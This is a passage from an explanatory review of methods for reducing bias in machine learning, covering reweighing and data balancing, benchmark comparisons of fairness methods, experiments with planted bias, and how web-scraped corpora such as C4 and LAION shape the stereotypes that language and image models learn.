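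A simpler method adds a copy of every record with the protected attribute swapped. Each woman in the file then has a male counterpart with the same income, debts and label, so sex no longer predicts anything else in the data. These counterparts may be unrealistic, because a man in the same job would probably earn more. Developers do something similar with text by swapping words such as "he" and "she".

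### What researchers have studied

Hort and colleagues collected 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers that use tables of data, up to July 2022. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. The counts overlap, and 70 publications combined several methods.

Most of this research relied on a few datasets. The 324 publications with experiments used 81 datasets in total and 2.7 each on average, but 48 datasets appeared in only one publication. Adult, a table from the 1994 US census, appeared in 77% of publications, and COMPAS, which concerns the risk that US defendants will reoffend, appeared in 51%. Adult's label records whether someone earned more than $50,000, and later research found that fairness results depend on the threshold chosen. A method may therefore do well on Adult partly because of an arbitrary threshold.

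Together, the publications used 109 fairness metrics, though 45% of the publications used only one. Of 114 publications that tested pre-processing methods, 50 did not compare them with any other method for reducing bias. Those 50 could show an improvement over doing nothing, but not over a simple method such as reweighing.

Hort and colleagues name five gaps. Researchers have not agreed on a common set of metrics, and few methods come with a guarantee that holds beyond the test data. Reliable records of protected attributes are often missing, which is a problem for reweighing because its formula uses each person's group. Experiments also need to cover more metrics, models and datasets. It is also unclear how well results on public datasets carry over to real applications, where the relevant groups may be harder to identify. For example, researchers often reduce the six demographic categories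 in COMPAS to "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian", and a method that works for two groups may not work for six.

Specialists in data management, who study how organisations store, clean and combine their records, have contributed relatively little. By the end of 2020, their main journals and conferences had published only 34 papers on bias in systems that support decisions, 17 of them full papers. This is a missed opportunity, because most pre-processing methods start from a finished table, while a database with built-in fairness rules could give a warning earlier, for instance when a query that combines two tables leaves out most of one group.

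### What developers use

Public code gives some idea of which methods developers have adopted. For *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), Das, Uddin and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 204 projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. About 71% were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials. The other 60 addressed practical problems, including credit approval and predicting which patients would stay in care.

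Das and colleagues report that, among the practical projects that tried to reduce bias, 44.8% used in-processing, 37.9% used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. These percentages match 13, 11 and 5 projects out of 29, so a few more projects could change the order. The pre-processing projects used resampling, which here includes reweighing, or transformed the features. None appears to have used relabelling.

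One project applied reweighing to data on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and then remeasured the bias in the dataset. Reweighing always reduces the gap in positive labels between groups to zero, because the formula sets the weights to remove it. To find out whether the method helped, a developer has to measure the gap in the model's predictions on new, unweighted data.

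Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found 62 tools for detecting or reducing bias, only 32% of which had received any code changes in the past year. Thirty could only detect bias, and the other 32 could also reduce it. Ten supported language models or other language technology. About half of the actively maintained tools offered in-processing, and slightly fewer offered pre-processing.

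Neither study covers companies' private code, and a search of software libraries would miss a team that collected more data instead. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments about the 13 libraries. Besides bugs and installation problems, developers struggled with what fairness meant in their own project, and they often asked which method to use.

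## How well do these methods do in tests?

To choose a method, developers can look at experiments that test several on the same data. Most report how much each method narrowed the gap between two groups and how much it reduced overall accuracy. But the gap can narrow because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse, so the results for each group matter too.

### Who gains and who loses

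In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how eight methods affected each group separately, using five datasets on income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), credit (German Credit), bank deposits and medical care. They combined these with different protected attributes and four kinds of model to create 44 tasks, 32 of which involved a single attribute such as sex. They ran every method 20 times on each task, each time training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest.

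Testing eight methods on 32 tasks gives 256 comparisons with an untreated model. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of them and fell in 8. The advantaged group's selection rate fell in 133 and rose in 19.

The table shows averages over the 32 tasks for five of the methods. FairSMOTE adds synthetic records and removes labels that it classes as biased, while LTDD removes the parts of features that it classes as biased. Adversarial debiasing changes how the model is trained, and equalized odds processing adjusts the finished model's predictions.

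| Method | Selection rate, advantaged group | Selection rate, disadvantaged group | True positive rate, advantaged group | True positive rate, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| FairSMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| LTDD | 45.6% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
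| Equalized odds processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Reweighing gives both groups the same rate of positive labels in the weighted training data, but the resulting models still selected the advantaged group more often, by 6 percentage points instead of 14. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate went from 10 points below the advantaged group's to slightly above it, and its false positive rate rose from 22.9% to 26.7%. Chen, Li and colleagues count the higher false positive rate as a benefit to the group, because more of its members get the favourable outcome. That is reasonable for a job interview but doubtful for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

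They call the pattern zero-sum. Earlier studies of image and text models had found that the methods lowered performance for the advantaged group, and often for everyone, without helping the disadvantaged group. One proposed explanation is that large image models trained under a fairness constraint fit their training data almost perfectly but then do badly on new data. By contrast, the models in the 2025 tests made errors on an average of 9% of their training data, and the methods affected the groups similarly in training and testing.

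"Zero-sum" overstates the result, though. A method called MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 28 of the 32 tasks and lowered the other group's in 15. So in at least 13 tasks, one group gained without a significant loss to the other. This is possible because the tests don't fix how many people a model may select. When a hospital has only 100 places on a programme, giving more of them to one group leaves fewer for the other.

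Chen, Li and colleagues then tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group, keeping the untreated model's predictions for everyone else. They compared this with applying it to both groups:

| Measure, over 32 tasks | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group's selection rate | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged group's selection rate | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 2 | 28 | 2 |
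| Gap in selection rates | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 2 | 23 | 7 |

They describe the one-sided version as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and they argue that fairness metrics are too narrow if they count it as a step back. This is a fair criticism of metrics that measure only the gap. But the advantaged group could hardly lose, since its predictions didn't change, and the burden moved to whoever runs the system. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the two-sided version. With 10,000 loan applicants, that would mean about 330 extra loans instead of 230. The lender would also have to know each applicant's group when deciding.

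A cruder method gave the disadvantaged group its own threshold, chosen to equalise selection rates. It was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. Its gap in selection rates was smaller in 19 tasks, but its gap in true positive rates was larger in 21, so MirrorFair would usually have been better for a developer who cared about equal opportunity.

The remaining 12 tasks divided people by two attributes at once, for instance into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. Seven of the methods could handle this, which gave 84 comparisons. The selection rate of the least favoured of the four groups rose in 57 comparisons and fell in 4, while that of the most favoured group fell in 41 and rose in 15. The second most favoured group's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25, and a developer who looked only at the top and bottom groups would miss those falls.

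### When the experimenter plants the bias

These tests score each method against the labels in the dataset, which may be wrong. With artificial data, an experimenter can introduce a known error and keep the true labels for comparison. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), includes experiments of this kind that he and four co-authors first published in 2023.

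They generated 100,000 artificial people, about half in each of two groups. Each person has a main feature R, such as a test score or salary, and a less important feature Q. A hidden score,

S = R − 2Q + random noise,

determines the label, which is positive if S is above a cut-off near the average. Without any planted bias, a standard model was right 86% of the time and treated the groups alike. The researchers then subtracted an amount β from one quantity for everyone in the disadvantaged group, and repeated the experiment with β rising from 0 to 9. For historical bias they lowered the real R or S. For measurement bias they left the real quantity alone and lowered only the recorded version.

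They tested blinding, which means deleting the column that records the group. They also tested giving each group its own threshold in the finished model, chosen to satisfy a fairness criterion. They did not test reweighing or relabelling, so the results show which criterion suits which source of bias, but give little evidence of how well methods that alter the training data would satisfy that criterion.

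| Planted bias | Blinding | Thresholds for demographic parity | Thresholds for equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, in the feature | No effect | Equal selection rates, but lower accuracy and wider gaps on other measures | Equal true positive rates at little cost in accuracy, but a wider gap in precision |
| Measurement, in the feature | Creates unfairness and lowers accuracy | Little to correct | Little to correct |
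| Historical, in the label | Equal selection rates | Much as for the feature | Much as for the feature |
| Measurement, in the label | Works | Works | Fails |

Blinding did nothing about historical bias in the feature, R, because R already carried the difference between the groups, and it did harm when the feature had measurement bias. Suppose an admissions test understates one group's ability by 50 points. A model that knows each applicant's group can learn that 550 from one applicant means the same as 600 from another. In the experiments, the untreated model made this kind of correction with only a slight loss of accuracy. A blinded model can't make it, so it underrates applicants from the group with the understated scores.

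Measurement bias in the label is the most misleading case. The thresholds for equal opportunity equalised true positive rates on the recorded labels but left them unequal on the true labels. As with the under-recorded medical need, the model would have looked fair to a developer who had only the recorded labels. Demographic parity avoided this problem because it doesn't use labels. Blinding worked because neither R nor Q was related to the group, so the model could not reproduce the false difference. In real data, the remaining features are usually related to the group. For example, a browsing history can reveal someone's gender.

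The two label cases differ less than they appear to in the table. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which reuses the same method of generating data, notes that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent under that method. In both cases the model trains on labels with β subtracted, and the only difference is which labels the experimenter decides are true. Equal selection rates then reduce accuracy under historical bias but correct an error under measurement bias. A developer who can measure accuracy only against the recorded labels would see it fall in both cases. The imagined bank is in this position until someone checks the payment records.

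A shortage of records from one group did little damage on its own. When the researchers removed members of that group at random, the model treated the groups alike until almost no members were left, because the same rule linked features to labels in both groups and the model could learn it from the larger one. When they kept mainly the members with low values of R, large gaps appeared between the groups in selection rates and true positive rates. Deleting R from the data made the model less accurate but created no gap between the groups unless some other bias was present.

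These results depend on the equations being simple. The planted bias usually penalised every member of the group by the same amount, an error that a separate threshold can undo. In a variant, bank clerks were strict with low-earning women and lenient with high-earning ones. Blinding still worked, but Baumann and his co-authors warn that group thresholds are less effective when the bias varies like this. When they planted two kinds of bias together, the effects added up, and they considered these results harder to interpret.

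### Balancing the groups

Balancing the number of records is easier to test on real data, because an experimenter can build several training sets from one large collection. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) started with 35,884 images of skin lesions, each from a different patient. They built seven training sets that ranged from all male to all female, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and a similar mix of ages. They tested every model trained on these sets on images divided equally between the sexes.

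Raumanns and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A standard model did better on men when at least 75% of the training patients were men. It did about equally well on both sexes when the training set was 50%, 75% or 95% female, and better on women only when the training set included no men. Having few training records therefore reduced performance much more for women than for men. The researchers can only guess why, but the model may rely on visual cues specific to men.

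They also tried two changes to the training. One made the model predict the patient's sex as a second task, and the other penalised it for containing information about sex. Both did best with balanced or mostly female training sets, where the standard model already had little or no gap, and helped least with mostly male sets, where the gap was largest.

Balancing the training set by age, however, did not even out the results. Raumanns and colleagues compared a training set weighted towards younger patients, one weighted towards older patients and one with equal numbers in five age brackets. All three produced models that did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worse on older ones. Even when the youngest bracket supplied only 5% of the training images and the oldest supplied 35%, the youngest patients got the best results, probably because wrinkles, pigment spots and visible blood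 vessels make lesions on older skin harder to read.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers repeated each set-up only five times and ran no significance tests. The set weighted towards older patients had 2,348 training images, about half as many as the one weighted towards younger patients, so differences in results between the age mixes may partly reflect the size of the sets. The patterns also changed on two outside collections, and the gap between the sexes was much smaller on one of them.

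Other medical studies that Raumanns and colleagues cite also show that balancing the sexes in training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance. A commercial skin-cancer system trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, showed no significant difference in performance between the sexes. A model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans did markedly better on women, although its training data contained equal numbers of women and men.

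Balancing is most likely to work when the imbalance itself misleads the model. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, built a toy example from images of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its usual colour in 99% of the images, so a model could learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape. Training on a smaller subset with equal numbers of images in usual and unusual colours reduced this problem. They warn that pruning a dataset too aggressively may amplify bias.

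### When more data helps

Extra records can close one gap and leave another open, as the lesion experiments show. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) explain why in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by splitting a model's error in each group into noise, bias and variance. "Bias" here is the statistical term and does not mean prejudice.

- Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features, because people with identical features have different outcomes.
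- Bias (B) is the error that arises because this kind of model, averaged over many possible training sets, still differs from the best possible rule.
- Variance (V) is the error that arises because the model would have come out differently with another sample of people.

For two groups, the gap in error is then

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|.

The three parts add up to each group's error when it is measured as squared error. For yes-or-no predictions, the parts must be weighted before they are added, because an unstable model will sometimes be right by accident about a person it usually gets wrong.

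More records reduce variance, so they help when one group has too few. A more flexible model reduces bias, which is large when, for instance, a straight line fits one group's pattern well and the other's badly. Neither reduces noise, the error that remains because the data lack information needed for the prediction. If doctors need a blood test to recognise a disease in women but can recognise it in men without one, a model trained on records without blood tests will make more errors for women, however many women the records include. Reducing that noise requires recording the test results. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors without using new information or departing from the best possible rule. Many fairness methods depart from that rule, and equalise errors by predicting less well for the group with less noise.

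A developer can estimate the value of more records before paying for them. The error in a group usually falls with the number of records n roughly as

error = α n^(−β) + δ,

where δ is a floor made up of noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. Suppose that α is 1.2 and β is 0.5 for both groups, and that the floor is 10% for men and 14% for women. With 10,000 men and 400 women, the errors are 11.2% and 20%, a gap of 8.8 points. Raising the number of women to 1,600 cuts the gap to 5.8 points, and raising it to 10,000 cuts it to 4. The last 4 points would remain however many women the developer added. To find the curve for a real dataset, the developer trains on subsets of increasing size and extends the trend.

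Chen, Johansson and Sontag tested the effect of adding training data from the Adult dataset. When the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap between women and men in false negatives (high earners classed as low earners) shrank by 40%. With all the training data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 points. Projections from the learning curves suggested that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 points. The gap in false positives was 7.8 points and was projected to be about 8 with unlimited data, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

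They then looked for people whose outcomes the features explained poorly. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. "Executive or managerial" may cover jobs with very different pay, and more specific job titles might give the model more information about the women.

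In a second dataset, of clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients, the task was to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients, so a small group doesn't always get the worst predictions. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so a hospital could check whether it is missing information about those patients in particular. In a third dataset, of book reviews, predicted ratings were less accurate for books by women, and the fitted curves suggested that enough additional reviews of those books could eliminate the gap.

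The method has two important limits. Noise is hard to estimate when there are many features. For the Adult dataset, one technique put it at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, while another gave ranges for the two groups that overlapped almost completely. Chen, Johansson and Sontag also don't analyze biased labels. At the imagined bank, the false defaults would count as part of the women's outcomes, and a developer might look for features that better predict those false defaults.

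### How far to trust the benchmarks

Like the field as a whole, this evidence relies on a few datasets. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit supply 36 of the 44 tasks in the comparison of eight methods. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among the known faults of these three. Adult's income threshold, for example, does not correspond to any decision that a lender or employer has to make. The medical dataset in the same comparison is meant for predicting who needs care, but its favourable label marks people who used a lot of it. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how such a proxy can understate the needs of Black patients.

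German Credit is also small, with 1,000 records, so a 30% test set contains 300 people. If 100 of them belonged to the smaller group and a model selected 70 of those, the standard error of that rate would be √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. That is more than the average change in selection rates that reweighing produced. Repeating the test on 20 random splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split draws on the same 1,000 people. A significant result therefore shows that a method reliably changes models trained on this dataset, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen with another 1,000 borrowers.

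To widen the evidence, Simson and colleagues assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets ranging from 118 records to 3.2 million, with software that prepares them all consistently. They left out 11 others because of doubtful origins, restricted access or similar problems. They paired the datasets with different protected attributes to create 136 scenarios, then tested seven fairness methods and an untreated model five times on each, which required 5,440 models.

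The methods often changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the changes were larger, better fairness frequently came with worse predictions. No method was consistently best. For example, the learned representations of Zemel and colleagues tended to rank well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing also ranked well, but often made predictions much less accurate. A developer therefore has little reason to expect the method that does best on the Adult dataset to do best on another.

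FairGround has limitations too. Nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. To make every method run, the researchers reduced each protected attribute to two groups, as others have often done with COMPAS.

The size of their study let Simson and colleagues ask which properties of a dataset predict how well a method will work. For all seven methods, an influential predictor of changes in equalized odds was how accurately someone could guess the protected attribute from the other columns. Differences between the groups' rates of positive labels mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. A developer who has recorded the protected attribute can calculate both properties before choosing a method.

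## What changes when the data is scraped from the web?

Reweighing and relabelling need a table in which every row has a group and a label. The text used to train a language model isn't annotated with either. Developers scrape billions of web pages to build a pretraining corpus, split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. The tokens themselves serve as both the features and the labels. Nobody has recorded who wrote a page or whom it describes. Developers then train the model further on smaller datasets, either to adapt it to a task (fine-tuning) or to turn it into a usable assistant (post-training).

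### From crawl to corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of them, C4, is unusually well documented because Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined both what it contains and what its makers threw away. Building such a corpus takes four steps, and each can drop some groups or give others extra weight:

1. Crawl. A program copies pages from the web. In a sample of C4's pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Some of their websites use foreign servers, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.
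2. Filter. C4's makers dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that software rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word on a blocklist. Rules like these favour edited, standard English.
3. Deduplicate. Developers delete copies, so that an article on 500 websites doesn't count 500 times. Without this step, a model gives extra weight to whatever people copy most. Nearly 30% of the entries in one large image collection, LAION-2B-en, are duplicates, according to earlier research cited in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023).
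4. Mix. Developers combine the crawl with other sources in proportions they choose. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% from a second web collection, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. That is far more than Wikipedia's share of the web, so its editors' choices about whom to write about count for more.

Filtering removes most of the scraped text. C4 began as 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens and ended as 365 million pages with 156 billion tokens.

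### Whose text the filters remove

C4's blocklist was originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 30 million pages that had passed the other filters. These were 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each page and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Many of the removed pages had little to do with obscenity. When the researchers grouped 100,000 of them by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

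Among the identity terms checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample of these pages, researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist therefore correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists, but dropping C4's would not have added much African American English to the corpus. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect software on 12 corpora and found that the dialect made up only 0.11% of C4's pages even before the blocklist was applied.

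| Corpus | Pages classed as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is filtered relatively little, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only highly educational pages. Newer filters use models to score a page's language, toxicity or quality, but they have a similar effect to the blocklist. Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. Oddly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as an example of good text.

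The percentages in the table are probably too high. Three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 of the C4 pages that the software had picked out. At every level of the software's confidence score, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half the pages, and many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. They thought 51% of the pages that did have such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were from company social media accounts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the C4 pages that the software had classed as African American English overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk.

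Keeping more of these pages could therefore teach a model a caricature of the dialect. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in the dialect. A developer may want a model that understands a dialect without imitating it, but can't tell from a count of pages whether the corpus will produce one.

Filters also miss much of what developers would like to remove. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several kinds of filter and found that quality filters left most of the toxic text in place. Newer corpora still have similar problems. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent's audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, found several batches of adult spam.

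### Audits of LAION

Models that work with images learn from pictures paired with text. The dataset LAION-400M contains about 400 million such pairs from Common Crawl. The text is mostly "alt text", the description a web page provides for people who can't see the picture. The dataset's creators used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to discard poor matches.

An image and caption can match well and still be harmful. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found image-text pairs depicting rape and pornography, along with racist slurs and malign stereotypes. Birhane and other colleagues later compared LAION-400M with the much larger LAION-2B-en and found substantial hateful text in both. In further work, they found that training on the larger collection could strengthen a model's stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals.

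Nobody had recorded the sex or race of the people in LAION's pictures, so earlier audits relied on captions or small samples. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the whole collection automatically. They used software to find people in the pictures and kept the 200 million who appeared large enough to classify. Three AI models labelled a sample by apparent sex and race, and the researchers trained classifiers on the labels the models agreed on.

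The classifiers labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. They labelled more than half as racially "unclear" and 28% as white, about four times as many as they labelled Black, the next largest group. The race labels are rough, though the classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 against 0.65).

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with the whole collection, people who appeared Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these pictures, Black people were about one and a half times as common, and White people were 22% less common. The people pictured could be victims or police officers, but a model trained to match captions with pictures can still learn to associate Middle Eastern and Black people with crime.

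### Tracing a model's bias to its corpus

These labels let Girrbach and colleagues test whether the data predict a model's associations. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the proportion of women in the pictures captioned with it, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They then measured how much more strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men.

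The correlation between the two was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Squaring these figures shows that the data explain 57% to 71% of the variation. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related LAION collection, the result was about 64%.

Girrbach and colleagues say that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure measures how well the data predict which words lean more towards women than other words do. If a model doubled every lean in the data, the figure would stay the same, so it can't show whether the model copied or exaggerated the bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures paired each word with people who weren't white.

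*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar link in text, using two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. These consist of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

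For each pair, they also measured how strongly the corpus linked the group with each description. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose "Italy" and "lazy" each appear in one passage in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together in one passage in a million. If they appear together in three passages in a million, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. A stereotype is well supported by the corpus if its PMI is higher than that of the opposite description.

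The models tended to prefer the stereotypes that their own corpora supported in this way. This correlation appeared within the first 2,000 training steps. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic English. The bias then changed little, even during post-training.

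Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training had altered the underlying mechanism. They scrambled the model's representation of the group in each sentence, which weakened the stereotyped preference, and then restored parts of the model's internal activity. Activity copied from the model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction worked about as well. Post-training had apparently left the learned associations in place.

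These tests measure the probability of a sentence, but a chatbot may still avoid writing a sentence with a high probability. They also don't cover models with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Changing the pretraining data

If a model learns stereotypes from its corpus, changing the corpus should change the stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of one billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A strict quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. In one case, mixing two corpora produced a higher StereoSet score (63.5%) than either corpus did alone (61.0% and 61.9%).

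Chance could explain much of this. When ten copies of a smaller model were trained on the same data with different random seeds, their CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points overall and by 19.4 points on sentences about physical appearance. The comparison of corpora used one model per corpus, so an effect of a few points may not be real.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Their evidence supports the claim that models acquire bias during pretraining, but it doesn't show that any particular change to the corpus would reliably reduce it.

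Removing offensive text can make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion tokens of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including an instruction to be respectful; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers; and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes.

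| Correction | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from ToxiGen, a benchmark whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. The model trained on data that included 4chan text scored worse before correction but better after every kind of correction. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering did little damage. With steering, the benefit of including 4chan text was greatest when it made up about 10% of the training data, and shrank at higher proportions.

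Li and colleagues think a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. Their tests of the models' internal activity support this, but the best proportion of toxic text in the training data could be different for a larger model. Toxicity is also not the same as group bias, since a model can produce polite text that treats every engineer as a man.

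### A pipeline for cleaning text

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model, so most tests of cleaner data use fine-tuning. The most complete is by Görge and colleagues, who built a pipeline with four parts and tried it on 50 million tokens of news, web text and Wikipedia:

1. Make word lists. A language model suggests words that identify each group, and a person checks them. For example, the reviewer rejected "manager" as a word for men because it can mean anyone. The final list for gender has 142 pairs.
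2. Count the groups. The representation score is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of these words and an equal share. The corpus had 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones. The female share was 28.4%, which is 21.6 points below half, so the score was 0.216.
3. Remove strong stereotypes. One language model flags possible stereotypes, and a larger one marks features such as whether the sentence generalises about a whole group. A formula turns these features into a score, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a threshold. For gender, it deleted 13,452.
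4. Swap group words. This is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, in which "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". Researchers often add the altered copies to the data, but Görge and colleagues replaced the original sentences to avoid doubling its size.

Swapping works less well on real text than on examples like that one. Görge and colleagues compared a simple version, which swaps words in half of the eligible sentences, with a careful one that skips sentences about politics or history, uses a language model to choose a suitable word, and checks the result for errors. A person then judged 100 decisions from each version, including decisions to leave a sentence alone.

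| Attribute | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, careful | Fall in representation score, simple | Fall in representation score, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

The careful version was better on both counts for gender, but for age and religion it found few sentences it could safely change. Writers often use "he" and "she" in sentences that have nothing to do with gender, but they seldom mention that someone is Buddhist unless it matters to the sentence, so changing the religion tends to make the sentence false or absurd.

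### Cleaner data, mixed results

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the data cleaned for gender: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on any text changes a model, so to isolate the effect of cleaning, they added a control fine-tuned on a similar amount of unchanged text. Most earlier studies had used only the original pretrained model for comparison.

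The results for the largest model show why this matters. RedditBias compares the model's responses to different groups, HONEST tests for hurtful sentence completions, and BBQ consists of questions that don't contain enough information to choose between two people. HellaSwag measures general ability. The last two rows come from a new test in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a". They give the female share of the gendered words in its completions, calculated from the published scores.

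| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | Unchanged text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (best is 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (best is 0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (best is 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag (higher is better) | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.546 |
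| Female words, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Female words, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

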